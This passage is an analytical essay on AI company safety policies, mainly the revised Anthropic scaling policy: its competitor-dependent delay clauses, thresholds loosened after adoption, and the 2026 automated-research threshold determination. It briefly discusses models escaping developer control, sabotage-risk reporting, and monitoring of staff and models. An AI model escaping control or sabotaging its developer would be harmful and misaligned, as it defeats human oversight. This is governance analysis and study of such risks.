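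| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To delay until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better mitigation, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
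| It has no clear lead, and at least one competitor is careless or its safety is unknown | No promise to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |

The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead requires it to delay for safety only as long as its lead lasts. If Anthropic were eight months ahead and could not show that its model was safe, it would have to wait. Safety work is a good use of that time, but once a competitor had nearly caught up, Anthropic could go ahead with the same model even if the risk had not fallen.

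The last row describes the most dangerous situation, and Anthropic promises least there. It is also likely to be the most common situation, because both promises to delay require good evidence about other companies, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Under Appendix A, Anthropic has no duty to wait when it is unsure about competitors, whereas the 2025 policy required stronger protections when the company was unsure about a model's abilities.

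Anthropic must still meet some conditions if it goes ahead in that situation. If it thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies its decision partly by the risk other companies pose anyway, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. The report must also explain the benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide alone.

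### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while careless ones continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue.

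Amodei has since argued more broadly that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes Anthropic can improve the industry by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

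GovAI, a research centre on the governance of AI, praised version 3 for being honest about the constraints on a single company. It worried about how much the policy relies on self-reporting, and that other developers might weaken their own promises in response. The second concern is a direct objection to Amodei's theory, because companies that copy Anthropic's good practices may also copy its exceptions.

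The most serious criticism is that Anthropic's old promise failed predictably. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts that the company's reasoning was sound and that nobody had to lie, but argues that the commitment "did not survive once it became a disadvantage". Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it revised the policy. The timing doesn't prove that investors caused the change, but a company with so much to gain from continuing is a poor judge of whether a pause would achieve anything.

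In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock market prospectus that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. In his reading, Anthropic will use embedded evaluators regardless of what the industry does, but will otherwise pace its development only if the industry does too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he adds that by racing to lead on safety, Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers even the practices at the "top" woefully inadequate.

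Anthropic's argument would be stronger if others were certain to continue. But every leading developer can make the same claim about its rivals, and each one's refusal to stop alone gives the others evidence that stopping is pointless. In Anthropic's favour, a policy that openly admits the company will not stop alone is better than a strict one it would quietly break under pressure. Anthropic also delayed its next pretraining run in November, although it had no published duty to do so.

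### Competitor clauses elsewhere

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower the safeguards it requires if it can confirm that another developer has produced a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

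Google DeepMind's 2025 framework treats some mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, and DeepMind's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This makes some sense for security, because guarding DeepMind's weights protects society much less if a thief can steal an equally capable model from a careless company. But the clause lacks OpenAI's conditions that the developer announce any change and keep its safeguards stronger than the careless company's.

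OpenAI's conditions are useful because outsiders would learn that the standard had fallen, but they still let the least careful developer influence everyone else's safeguards. If that developer blocks 10% of dangerous requests, a competitor that drops from blocking 99% to 20% still counts as more protective. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but a company can interpret it as covering only the small amount of risk it adds itself.

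### How small additions become a large risk

Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and attackers can choose whichever is easiest to misuse. With strong safeguards on all five, the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack is 0.1%. If one developer weakens its safeguards, attackers switch to its model, and the risk rises to 1%. Each further developer that does the same adds only a little risk, because attackers already have a model that is easy to misuse.

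| Developers with weak safeguards | Yearly risk | Added by the latest one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9 points |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.1 points |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.1 points |
| 4 | 1.3% | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.1 points |

Each of the last four developers can truthfully say that its marginal risk, the amount it added, was only 0.1 percentage points. Together they added 0.4 points, four times the entire original risk. No developer can now reduce the total by more than 0.1 points on its own, so none has much reason to restore its safeguards. If all five restored them, the risk would fall by 1.3 points. This supports Anthropic's claim that one company can't solve the problem alone, but it also shows why a rule that lets each company follow the others is dangerous.

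The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control. Models that people could misuse are partly interchangeable because an attacker needs only one, but a model that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger however careless other companies are. If each of five developers runs a separate 0.5% yearly risk of such an escape, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. If one developer stops, the chance falls by about a fifth, to about 2.0%, so the risk from the other four doesn't excuse that developer for continuing. It could still argue that stopping would leave it unable to influence the others, but that argument depends on a prediction about the industry, not on its own model adding little risk.

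Anthropic has two protections against this kind of drift. It must say so when one of its models poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds relatively little to the industry's total risk. For novel biological and chemical weapons, it also keeps a fixed baseline: a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

### Thresholds that changed after adoption

A company can also relax a commitment by changing what triggers it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists changes to two thresholds since the previous edition. The original wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

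| Threshold | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI R&D | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A model could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing cause harm far beyond that of COVID-19 | A model could let a well-resourced team do without one of the few hundred or so leading specialists it would otherwise need, and cause harm comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19 |

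Anthropic revised the weapons threshold in May to "better track the threat model of concern". The new threshold is stricter in that it counts a weapon as harmful as COVID-19, where previously the weapon had to be far worse. But it is looser about the model's role, because the model must now stand in for a rare specialist from start to finish, not just help significantly. Suppose a model raised an expert team's chance of success from 1% to 3%, but the team still needed a leading specialist for one step. That would arguably have crossed the February threshold but would not cross the current one.

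The R&D threshold changed more than once. In April, Anthropic clarified that doubling the rate of progress referred to the abilities of AI systems, because readers could have taken it to mean the productivity of researchers. The two differ because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold should not count cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing. In Anthropic's example of a doubling, normal progress multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9 in a year, and doubled progress multiplies them by 9 × 9 = 81. Suppose a chip shortage would have reduced the normal factor to 3, but AI systems doing research brought it back up to 9. Progress would be twice as fast as people could have achieved alone, but no faster than before the shortage, so the threshold would not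 be met.

Anthropic's reason for the July change is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this case progress might continue at the same speed. That reason is fair, but a company in that position would depend just as heavily on AI systems doing its research that its staff might not be able to supervise, and this would not trigger the threshold.

Anthropic's earlier changes show a pattern of relaxing rules it had found hard to apply. In 2024 it finished one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months because rushed testing was less thorough. It also stopped requiring a fixed safety margin between a model's measured abilities and the threshold, because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models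 could automate entry-level research. Its new policy two weeks later had no separate threshold for such research, but it did require Anthropic to report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

Each of these reasons is plausible, and keeping a badly designed threshold would not make anyone safer. But a company learns most about a threshold's faults as its models approach it, which is also when the company has the most to gain from moving the threshold. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the company moved it to fix a fault or to avoid being held to it.

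### The threshold Anthropic met in November

In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the R&D threshold. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a stock market filing made on 2 November, warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the next amendment, filed on 10 November, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The last two statements can both be true because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

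Acting on a forecast is sensible here, since a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic may already have been very close to the threshold in the summer. In August it reported that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted report that the factor was 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. A factor of 1.97 would not have satisfied Anthropic's 2025 policy, which required it to show that it was well short of the threshold.

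Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, describes the result as Anthropic activating part of its policy on the eve of its stock market listing. Version 3.4 specifies what Anthropic must do once it meets the threshold:

- complete ambitious research projects on defending its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers;
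- keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
- systematically assess its models' alignment, partly by examining their internal workings and testing its own auditing methods;
- make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants together;
- report its progress and findings in its Risk Reports, subject to outside review.

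The policy sets no deadline for these measures, and none of them requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Anthropic says it had already met the red-teaming goal for its filters against biological and chemical weapons. The comparable threshold in the 2025 policy was much more demanding, because it would have required security against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic now recommends roughly that level of protection for the industry, along with safeguards against misuse by the company's chief executive.

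The duty of outside review is also not entirely clear. Elsewhere, the policy requires a full review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the R&D threshold. Anthropic based its November determination on its expectations and did not name such a model, so it could argue that the detailed rules, which give reviewers an almost unredacted report and bar them from having a financial interest in the company, do not apply yet.

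Appendix A may also have applied, because it covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". Anthropic would have a duty to delay as the leader only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic probably can't get that evidence. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

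On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, responded to the announcement with a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI. Signatories included a co-founder of xAI and a co-founder of Hugging Face. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improvement to investors as a competitive advantage.

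### What could make a threshold hold

A company would find it harder to loosen a threshold if someone outside it had to approve the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto under the policy. Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so even a veto might not be enough. A regulator or standards body without shares in the company would be a stronger check, though it would need enough expertise to recognise when a threshold really is faulty.

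Notice periods would help even without a veto. Anthropic may publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect. The July revision took effect on the 8th, and the August *Risk Report* judged models as they stood on the 15th. With 90 days' notice, Anthropic would have had to judge them by the earlier wording. Companies could tighten a threshold immediately and wait only before loosening it, but someone would have to decide which kind of change each revision made, and the new weapons threshold is tighter in some ways and looser in others. A simpler rule would require companies to report their results under both the old and new wording for a year, so readers could see whether the change had altered any decision.

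Shared standards address the problem with competitors more directly. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful, but it has no reliable way to get that evidence. An auditor that applied the same tests to every leading developer could provide it, but would need to see confidential material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help other companies go faster. An auditor bound to secrecy could use such evidence to assess every company without sharing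 it with their competitors.

Only a law could stop a developer from leaving the arrangement when it became expensive. A law would also remove the main excuse for weakening a promise, because competitors would have to wait too. Anthropic thinks the best way to apply its industry recommendations is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

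But a national law can't bind foreign developers. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. If he is right, the United States could require a delay of two or three months without losing its lead, but a halt until developers met a strict threshold could last longer than that lead. Congress would then face the same choice as Anthropic, unless China had agreed to a similar limit and each country could check that the other was complying.
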